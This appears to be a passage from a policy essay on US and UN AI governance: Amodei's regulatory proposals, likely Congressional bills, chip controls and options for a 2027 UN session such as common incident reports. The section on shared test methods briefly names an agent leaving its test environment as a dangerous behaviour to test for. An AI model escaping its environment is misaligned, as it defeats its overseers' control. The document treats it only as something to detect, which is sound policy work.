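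*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who is leaving office, complained similarly about technology executives who write their own rules and fund politicians.

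The charge of regulatory capture is serious because Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants to require of its competitors. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small start-ups. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. The test will be whether Anthropic lobbies for these positions on liability and state law when Congress drafts a bill.

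### What Congress might pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Newsweek reports a range of plans:

- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.
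- Two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety that rejects both inaction and a ban.

Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip controls. The Chip Security bill, as first introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of checking their location. That could give the US government one of the tools an international agreement would need. But the requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those in Tennessee.

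Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any AI bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress, so a law on testing or incident reports looks more likely than a cap on training compute.

State laws cannot fully replace federal law. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. California can require companies to publish their safety plans, but only the federal government can offer China a deal in which both countries limit AI training.

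China is also the main difficulty with acting alone. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a waiting period would delay AI that can do most white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which could use up 30% to 80% of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter chip controls, better security and action against Chinese companies that train on the output of American models. Those measures might let the United States wait a few months without losing its lead, but not slow down for many years.

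### Do these proposals draw on the UN?

The American proposals show little visible influence from the UN. The employees published their letter three weeks after the Geneva session and asked for an international effort, but they named no UN body. Amodei's three steps go from companies to democracies to talks with authoritarian governments, and he assigns the checking to evaluators such as METR. His account of the Hugging Face incident relied on METR's investigation, published in August. The Scientific Panel did not publish its brief on the incident until September.

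The demand for limits on American developers came from their own employees and executives after an accident, and it would probably exist even if the Dialogue had never met. Evidence can still influence a bill that doesn't mention it, and congressional staff may well read the Panel's next report.

The letter's signatories want governance tools that work across countries, and the Dialogue could still take up those that are uncontroversial enough for 193 governments to agree on.

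### What the New York session could do

**A common incident report** is the best candidate for May 2027. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and the OECD has a scheme for classifying incidents. Governments could agree on a short form for reporting which system was involved, what it did, which countries it affected, whether it is under control and whom to call. They could also ask developers to send the form to every affected government within, say, 72 hours.

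Such a form would help a country like Australia, which is not part of the US-China alert channel. The Australian public learned of the break-in at the country's health database only about three months after it happened. Two measures of success would be the number of days between an incident and the first notice to the affected government, and whether the EU's AI Office and South Korea accept the same form.

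**Shared test methods** would take longer. Governments could choose one or two dangerous behaviours, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and ask several national institutes to check for them in the same model. If the institutes got very different results, the test would need work. The effort would succeed if a regulator in one country accepted a test done in another, and a developer began running the agreed test before release.

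**A standard way to count training compute** would prepare for a threshold without setting one. The EU and South Korea use different thresholds, and regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Developers can also count differently, for instance by leaving out the compute used to train a larger model that the final one learned from. The understandings could include a request for technical bodies to produce a common method by 2028. It would be easy to check whether two or more national laws refer to that method.

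Ansari recommends that countries also start work now on standards for chip registers and for checking the identity of cloud customers. These subjects are harder for the Dialogue because Taiwan makes most of the chips and has no seat, and the United States may see a register as a step towards global control. The Panel could still write a brief comparing the tools, which would not need anyone's consent.

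Adoption alone would be weak evidence that the session had worked, because governments often sign up to what they were already planning. Researchers should record the draft laws and company policies of April 2027, before the text exists, and compare them with those a year later. If a country's draft already contained the OECD's incident scheme, the UN deserves no credit for it. It would be better evidence if a government that had no plan in April used the New York form the next year, or if a developer sent the form to a foreign government it had no legal duty to tell.
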